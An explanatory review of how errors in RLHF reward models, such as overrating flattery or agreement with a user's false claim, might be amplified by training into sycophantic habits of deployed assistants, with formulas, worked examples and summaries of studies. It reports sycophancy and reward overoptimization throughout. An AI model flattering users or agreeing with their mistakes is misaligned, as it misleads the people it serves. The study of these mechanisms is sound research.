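# From reward model errors to harm in deployed AI assistants: what has been traced and what has not

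## How a wrong score could reach a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. In one of the later stages of training, a second model, called the reward model, scores the assistant's answers, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that score well. The scores are meant to approximate human judgement, but they are often wrong. A reward model may score an answer higher because it is long, sounds confident, or agrees with a user who has made a mistake.

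Users never see a reward model's scores, so a wrong score can hurt someone only if training changes what the assistant writes, the change lasts until release, and people act on the answers. OpenAI has published accounts of two habits that reached users: the sycophancy of an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, and the "goblin" habit, a verbal tic that the company explained in April 2026. Much of the other evidence covers only part of this process, and identifying which part requires knowing how the training works.

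### How developers train an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

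Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, written by people or by other models, until it replies like an assistant. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If the model is asked the same question many times, it will give some answers more often than others, and further training changes how often it gives each one.

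Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, so developers then collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and chooses one. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to look better than the other, and both may be wrong. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

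The developer fits a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard way to fit it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

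P(annotator prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being the one an annotator prefers. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't include whether an answer is true. If annotators lean toward the more flattering answer, the best-fitting scores will tend to be higher for flattering answers.

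Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Pushed too far it produces garbage: Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in an absurd answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy is trained to maximize

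average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses 1/β where Lambert uses β, so in its formulas a large β means a weak penalty. Optimization pressure is how hard the procedure pushes toward high scores. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the move is good or bad.

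Best-of-N sampling is a way to optimize against the reward model with less compute than a full training run. It draws N answers from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger N makes the selection stricter. Researchers often use best-of-N as a stand-in for full training, which is reasonable, though Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point. A best-of-N result shows which answers the reward model would select, but it is weaker evidence about what a real training run would produce.

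Commercial pipelines are more complicated than this outline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The weight given to each signal also affects what the model learns, so a habit can appear after the weights change even if no single score has become less accurate.

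### Three kinds of reward signal

Public accounts tend to use "reward" for anything that steers training. This section uses "reward signal" as the general term and separates three sources of it, because they go wrong in different ways and need different fixes.

A trained reward model, the kind described above, is fitted to comparisons. Its errors come from the annotators, gaps in the data, or the fitting.

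An AI judge is a language model that grades answers against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such grades to train models, with checklists as the criteria, and presents the method as an alternative to learning from preferences. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continual training of large models, lists judge-graded rewards for completeness, adherence to a prescribed identity and alignment with a written constitution. A wrong grade may come from a badly worded criterion or the judge's biases. It may also come from noise, as *Thomson* warns that the spread in a judge's grades mixes real differences between answers with randomness in the judge's output. A developer can rewrite a criterion in an afternoon, which is much cheaper than replacing a set of human comparisons.

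Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, blurs the boundary somewhat, because a language model picks the better of two answers using written principles and the developer then trains a reward model on those picks. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but pass their biases systematically into the trained model.

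The third source is raw user feedback, such as thumbs up or down, emoji reactions, and whether the person keeps talking. These users aren't asked to compare two answers or check a fact. Developers can use the data directly as a measure of success or train a model to predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for Meta's AI chatbot, trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction. It was used alongside a helpfulness reward model, built from expert annotators' comparisons, and a safety model.

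*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A Bradley-Terry reward model provides the main score, and smaller models predict user behaviour, which stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The researchers ended up using two of the signals they tried, whether the user continues within ten minutes or gives a thumbs up, to select examples for fine-tuning. They consider how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning to be an open question.

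The phrase "trained on user feedback" covers quite different set-ups. When OpenAI described a reward signal "based on user feedback" in GPT-4o, it did not say whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used directly as rewards or to train a reward model that then scored the policy's responses.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user where the facts call for correction or qualification. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is being sycophantic, whereas a model that agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 6 is correct. A test that counted every agreement as sycophancy would therefore penalize accurate answers, and a reward model that scored agreement above contradiction in the second case would not be making an error. In their mathematical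 analysis, Shapira and colleagues likewise count agreement only on prompts that state or imply something false.

Flattery is harder to define. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic whether or not the user's claim is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer shifts toward it; and the shift compromises truthfulness, scrutiny or needed correction. Under this test, unfounded praise can be sycophantic, but warmth, empathy and genuine agreement alone are not. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that a model should not bend its judgement to the user, but finds that the status of "social" sycophancy depends on context. The stricter test seems better for questions about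 harm, since gushing praise for someone who is right about a sum leaves them no worse informed. However, it requires someone to judge whether the correction was needed.

### The five links

For a reward signal's error to harm a user, five things have to happen:

1. The reward signal favours something it should not.
2. The policy produces that thing often enough for training to reinforce it.
3. Optimization raises its frequency.
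4. The higher frequency survives later training and the checks before release.
5. Users meet the behaviour and are harmed by it.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he will put his savings into a service that delivers single lemons by courier, and his own figures show that each delivery costs more than the customer pays. A sycophantic answer would call the plan brilliant instead of pointing out the loss.

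Suppose that annotators comparing two such answers mostly chose the praise, because it sounded kind or because they didn't check the arithmetic. The reward model then scores praise for bad plans a point higher, on average, than criticism of them. This difference is a reward gap. An error like this, which someone can find by examining the reward model alone, is a static error. The error may never reach a user. Better annotators would have prevented the gap, and in a mixed pipeline, an AI judge that checks the figures could outweigh it. As a precaution at this stage, Nie and colleagues filtered their comparison pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep their reward model from relying on either.

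Next, the policy has to write the praise. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the policy produces, so an error about answers it never gives has no effect. The same limit applies to best-of-N sampling. If 5% of the policy's answers praise the lemon plan, a set of 16 will include at least one such answer 56% of the time, and the faulty reward model can pick it. If only one answer in 10,000 praises the plan, about one set in 600 will include one. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, so a probability near zero usually stays near zero. Repeated rounds weaken this protection, because a later round may start from probabilities that an earlier one has raised.

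If the praise starts at 5%, a reward gap does not guarantee that it will become more common. The drift penalty may be too strong, or the training run too short. The reward model may also give even more points for a clear table of costs. Such tables tend to appear in the critical answers, so training would then make the praise rarer despite the error. Showing this third link requires measuring the behaviour before and after training. An ablation, which repeats the run without the suspect signal and compares the results, gives better evidence.

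Suppose the praise reaches 40%. A later round of supervised fine-tuning on candid business advice might bring it back down. If it doesn't, release checks might catch it. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests, and trials with a small share of users. Each check can detect only what it measures, so a test of mathematics and coding won't detect the praise, and a trial that counts thumbs up might even favour the flattering version.

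Finally, the man reads the answer. He may laugh at it, ask an accountant, or find that the bank will not release the money. He may also lose his savings in a venture he would have started whatever the assistant said. Once a model is public, it is fairly easy to show that users were exposed to such answers, but much harder to show that the answers harmed them, because that requires some idea of what they would have done after reading a candid answer.

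Finding an error in a reward model and a matching harm in a deployed assistant does not show that the first caused the second. An assistant might praise bad plans because its pretraining text or example answers were full of polite encouragement, even if a reward model played no part. Establishing the connection requires tracing the assistant's behaviour to a particular reward signal, which outsiders are badly placed to do. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, noted that no major lab had openly released a reward model. They examined ten open ones instead and wrote that the distortions they found "risk propagating" to deployed assistants, but they had observed only the first link in the chain. For any piece of evidence, it therefore matters which of the five links somebody observed and in which system.

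## Theory: when optimization amplifies an error and when it does not

A reward model that overrates flattery won't necessarily produce a flattering assistant. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it will, assuming idealized training that exactly maximizes average reward minus the drift penalty. They call the starting model the base policy, and in their formulas a larger β means more optimization pressure.

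### The covariance result

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base policy gives answer y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the score. Making an answer more likely brings in more of its reward but also adds to the penalty, which depends on the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

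π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now pick a trait, such as agreeing with a false claim, and let g(y) be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. After training, the trait's frequency is the base-policy average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the frequency before training leaves

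change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights. Z is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. If the trait starts at frequency p, the same expression can be written as

change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of answers with the trait and m₀ is the average weight of the others. Under weak pressure e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, which gives

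change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The sign of the reward gap determines whether a small amount of training amplifies or reduces the error. Anyone with access to the reward model and some sample answers can estimate the gap without training anything.

Suppose every answer praising the lemon-delivery plan scores exactly one point more than every answer criticizing it. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^β. If 20% of answers praise the plan before training, the odds are 1 to 4. At β = 1 they become 2.72 to 4, so about 40% of answers praise it after training.

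| Praise before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 5% | 13% | 51% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

A value of β can't be interpreted without the gap, because the effect depends only on their product. A three-point gap at β = 1 has the same effect as a one-point gap at β = 3.

The same reward model produces very different changes in the four rows because of the p(1 − p) factor, which is 0.16 for a trait that starts at 20% and about 0.001 for one that starts at 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a protection for models whose base policy gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user believes, since training then has little agreement to amplify. The protection is limited, though. At β = 3 the rare trait still becomes twenty times as common, which could matter for a product with many users, and at β = 10 it would reach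 96%.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N has its own version of the result. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if it beats the other N − 1 draws, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. So

change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Apart from ties, this describes the procedure exactly and assumes nothing about how well training works. As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks toward zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so a trait becomes more common when it is overrepresented among those answers.

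Only rank matters here, so an answer that leads by a hundredth of a point is chosen just as surely as one that leads by ten. In training, the size of the lead matters a great deal. The two methods usually have effects in the same direction, but the sizes of those effects can differ greatly.

### Rare answers with very high scores

Under strong optimization pressure, the average gap can be misleading about the direction of the effect. Exponential weighting magnifies large scores, so a few extreme answers can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, and the lemon plan can serve as a numerical example.

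Suppose praise always scores 1. Most critical answers score 0, but 1% of them include a clear table of costs and score 5. Critical answers therefore average 0.05, which is 0.95 points less than praise. If praise starts at 20% of answers, its share rises to 27% at β = 0.5, then falls to 22% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 2. At β = 2, an answer with a table has a weight of about 22,000, against 7 for praise, so nearly every answer has a table.

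Here the reversal helps the user, but it would harm them if the rare high scores belonged instead to an unusually gushing kind of praise, with ordinary criticism scoring 1 and ordinary praise 0. In that case, praise falls from 20% to 14% at β = 0.5 but climbs to 88% at β = 2. An auditor who checked only the average gap would have predicted an improvement.

With the original scores, where tables of costs are rare but score highest, best-of-16 raises praise to about 86%, because most sets of 16 contain some praise and no table. Praise falls back to 20% only at around 200 draws per prompt. Ideal training at β = 1 left praise at 22%, even though it moves the policy about as far from its starting point, measured by KL, as best-of-16 does. A best-of-N experiment with a modest N can therefore miss an effect of extreme scores that would appear in training.

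### From annotators' choices to the gap

In this analysis, the reward gap comes from the annotators' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They show that if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, the reward gap equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that an annotator picks the agreeing answer.

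Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose nine in ten praising answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is so excessive that it loses 99% of the time. Praise wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model scores it slightly lower on average. Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The paper includes a four-answer example in which annotators favor agreement by average log-odds but the fitted scores lean the other way. It also proves that the gap will be positive if the annotators' bias is large enough relative to the fitting error.

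Annotators may favour agreement with a false claim because supportive answers feel kinder or because they share the mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. The mechanism isn't specific to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to annotators under sustained strain, whose condition might change what they reward regardless of what the user believes.

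### What the tests found

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test set. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

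Agreeing with a mistake had a higher average score than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a large minority. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer.

The next test was whether the gap predicts the effect of selection. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, which had no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This is decent evidence that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence about training, since the same reward model was used to sort the prompts and select the answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but it was an existing open model, and comparing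 the two versions can't show which part of the training made the difference. Experiments that plant a known error in the reward and then train on that reward address this more directly.

The estimate of 30–40% has several problems. The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may be a preference for an encouraging tone. Some prompts are also odd choices for measuring agreement with falsehoods, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. The figure also may not apply to commercial reward models, which are often much larger and trained on private data.

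The paper also derives a remedy, which it does not test. If a developer can detect agreement with a false claim, subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer will stop training from making agreement more common. The smallest penalty that works is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), which is exactly one point in the lemon example with a constant one-point gap. Detection is difficult because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

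### Is sycophancy an error at all?

Whether the gap is an error depends on the standard used, and there are at least two. If most annotators prefer the praise, a reward model that scores praise higher has predicted their choices correctly, but its score is still wrong when judged against the arithmetic of the lemon plan. Shapira and colleagues view sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. They contrast it with rewards that check an answer directly, for example by running a program's tests, where a bonus for agreeing with the user would be a clear specification failure.

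More comparisons and a larger reward model would reproduce the annotators' leanings more faithfully, so the gap would remain. To close it, the developer has to change the question, the annotators or the source of the judgement. Shapira and colleagues see their result as support for feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by other models, although AI judges have biases too.

Annotators' choices also may not be a good record of what users want. An annotator who reads a stranger's business plan has no money at stake. The man with the lemon plan might enjoy the praise but, if asked, say he would rather know about the loss. For questions about harm, the facts and the user's interests seem like the right standard. By that standard, the gap is an error even when the reward model has learned the annotators' choices exactly.

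### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer labeled better. If the labels come from annotators who like flattery, a preference for flattery will count as correct. But accuracy would be a poor guide to the outcome of training even with perfect labels.

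Accuracy ignores margins. A reward model that wrongly scores praise above criticism by 0.01 points and one that does so by 3 points make the same single mistake on a test, but the consequences for training are very different. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give. When the variance is low, the policy gets almost no signal about how to change. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A policy can therefore improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model, and quickly with a much less accurate one.

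In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the true preferences. Five learned reward models each ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The researchers made a sixth with perfect accuracy by keeping the true ranking, but they squeezed its scores together, which reduced their variance. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, and accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately handicapped sixth model, and the comparison covers only a handful of reward models.

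For the first couple of passes, training on some of the less accurate reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

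A sycophantic gap itself adds to the variance of scores, by p(1 − p) × gap² for a trait with frequency p. A policy can therefore quickly learn a large, consistent bias toward a fairly common kind of answer. The covariance formula describes where training would end up if it ran to its optimum, while reward variance affects how far toward that optimum a real run gets.

Test answers may also differ from the answers the policy gives later. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but still produces a policy far worse than the best available. This happens mainly because optimization changes which answers the policy gives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two ordinary answers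 have a probability of 49% each, and the better one scores higher. The third, with a probability of 2%, is the worst but scores highest. The reward model looks informative on typical answers, but strong optimization makes the policy favor the third.

Benchmark results are consistent with this theory. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on the benchmark, yet the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, though such small differences between policies may mean little. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a justification before they choose. On one dataset, the accuracy of their choices correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a measure that also accounted for their reasoning correlated at 0.95.

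### Harmless and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong scores by their effect on training. It analyses policy gradient, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use for reinforcement learning, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact calculations.

Some errors are harmless, or "benign" in their terms. If an answer's wrong score is still below the policy's current average score, training will generally make that answer less likely, so it makes little difference whether the score should have been −0.5 or −0.9. Errors on very improbable answers also have almost no effect for a limited period of training, even if the algorithm takes every possible answer into account, because each answer's influence on the policy is proportional to its probability.

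Beneficial errors are less intuitive. Suppose the base policy often gives the lemon entrepreneur a mediocre answer, that the idea is promising but the costs need a look, and rarely gives a much better one that works out the loss on each delivery. A correct reward model gives the mediocre answer a fairly good score, and because the policy produces it so often, training makes it even more likely. The better answer becomes rarer still, and progress can stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer as terrible would let the policy move straight to the better one.

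By the same reasoning, a reward model can do harm in a second way, besides the familiar error of giving a bad answer the top score. It can slow training by giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy gives often. Undeserved partial credit for gentle flattery might do this, even if frank criticism still scores highest.

Whether an error helps or hurts thus depends on the policy and the algorithm as well as the reward model. To build a better test from this idea, Shang and colleagues trained four language models, each against 13 reward models, and compared ordinary accuracy with a version that discounts mistakes likely to be harmless. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. The theory explains why accuracy is misleading,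 but nobody has yet used it to reliably predict how training will go from the reward model alone.

### Overoptimization

Much of this work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

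The gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not give a better gold score at any given distance from the start, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

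They also imply that when the gold score falls, either the noise in the proxy is not well-behaved or the proxy's errors are systematic. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimization would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising.

Overoptimization differs from the amplification of sycophancy, though the two are easy to confuse. Overoptimization begins after the gold score peaks, so a cautious developer can try to stop training before then. A trait with a positive reward gap starts to spread at the beginning of training, while overall quality may still be improving. The gold model was also a model of human preferences. If people like flattery, a gold score built from their choices could count more flattery as improvement, and developers would see no decline in the score.

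*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later found that whether a KL penalty protects quality depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can give a few vastly overrated answers while barely increasing its KL divergence. Its average reward can then grow without limit while its real usefulness stays at its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality keep rising. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. But the researchers doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and a consistent bonus for agreeing with false claims is clearly related to it.

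Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of comparison data, which the 2022 formulas had left without a clean rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the budget and the logarithm of the data sets the limit. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further only as the logarithm of the data grows, and the gains are small. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical limit by less than 40%. In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted curve closely fitted the peak gold scores for both best-of-N and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy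 or use human judgements, but name both as next steps.

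## Inspecting reward models and matching their errors to assistants' habits

Anyone who can download a reward model can look for static errors in it. The basic method is to compare the scores of two answers to the same prompt that differ in one respect, and to repeat this over many prompts. This needs far less computing power than training a policy, so academic groups can do it, and they have found many errors. Some of these resemble habits that users know from ChatGPT and similar assistants. Papers on reward models often suggest that the errors cause the habits, but few test the steps in between.

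### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers who write test pairs by hand find only the errors they thought to look for. In 2025 Christian and colleagues instead used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code. There were about 256,000 possible answers for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Sorting the scores ranks every answer, so the search can't miss one with an unexpectedly high score.

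All ten reward models did well on a standard benchmark, yet their rankings differed a lot. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of code at the bottom. In a further test, the models ranked about 7,500 items (people, things and concepts). The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. An error in one public reward model is therefore weak evidence that another has the same error, even when both score well on the same benchmark.

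Both of these reward models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "blacks" for one and "homosexuals" for the other. These scores alone might mean little, since the name of a group is an odd answer to the question. So Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but the oddness of the question does not easily explain such a large gap.

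Another search, for short strings with very low scores, found "Jews" as an answer to both the question about the greatest thing ever and the question about the worst. A very low score is right for the second question, where the answer names an ethnic group as the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness causes the low scores. Words for these groups appear often in the unsafe answers that annotators reject, so a reward model may learn to give low scores to the words themselves. The researchers did not test this explanation.

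The researchers warn that such distortions "risk propagating through the downstream large language models now deployed to millions", but the paper says it remains unclear how a reward model's quirks interact with the pretrained model and the drift penalty during training. One-token answers are a particularly poor guide to which quirks carry over. The researchers found that the tokens fine-tuned language models were most likely to give as an answer were mainly common words such as "The" and "A", so most of a ranking of 256,000 tokens covers answers that training will never encounter. The longer answers with the highest scores were often ungrammatical strings with emoji, which a policy held close to its starting point is unlikely to produce.

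A low score for a word on its own also doesn't show that an ordinary paragraph about Jewish history or gay marriage would get a low score. To test that, someone would have to compare full answers that differ only in the group they mention.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) retested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst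 thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

The same split appears in the language models on which developers build these reward models, even straight after pretraining. To show this, the researchers ran the theory of reward training backwards. For any two language models, they could solve the formula for ideal training to find the reward that would turn one, π₁, into the other, π₂:

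r(y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + a constant

Used directly, this formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted each token by its average probability under the two models:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Out of about 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" came second to last, ahead only of the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and "Freedom" beat "Love" in every one.

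Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, used the same comparisons and settings for both, and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, and the Gemma and Llama reward models came close together at roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both at that point.

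Two public reward models still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their developers used a method designed to preserve features of the underlying language model.

These runs are good evidence that some of a reward model's biases come from neither the annotators nor the comparisons. The paper goes further and says that the bias appears as "meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior", citing the tokens that the reward models score highest. On average, the top ten tokens for the Gemma-based reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for the Llama-based ones included between three and four communion words and two or three agency words. The researchers did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

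### Tools that find or remove biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ordinary answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, for example by changing a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into one that told the user how right they were to ask. It then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the trait, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Four public reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

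The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. They chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing a trained reward model with an AI judge could therefore make sycophancy worse.

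To find the source of the errors, Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, but this slight preference had become a strong one in the reward models.

Two newer tools are meant to find or repair such biases with less guesswork. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. It identifies the features that respond most reliably to formatting and switches them off during scoring. In six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the right answer did, presumably because the reward models had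 been using formatting as a shortcut in both cases.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to guess why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each guess twice, by adding the feature it named to the rejected answer and by removing that feature from the preferred one. For one reward model, 48% of the guesses changed the score in the expected direction in both tests, compared with 36% of guesses by GPT-4o. For another reward model, the method identified padding, polished wording and repetition of the user's own details as features that might raise a score without improving the answer.

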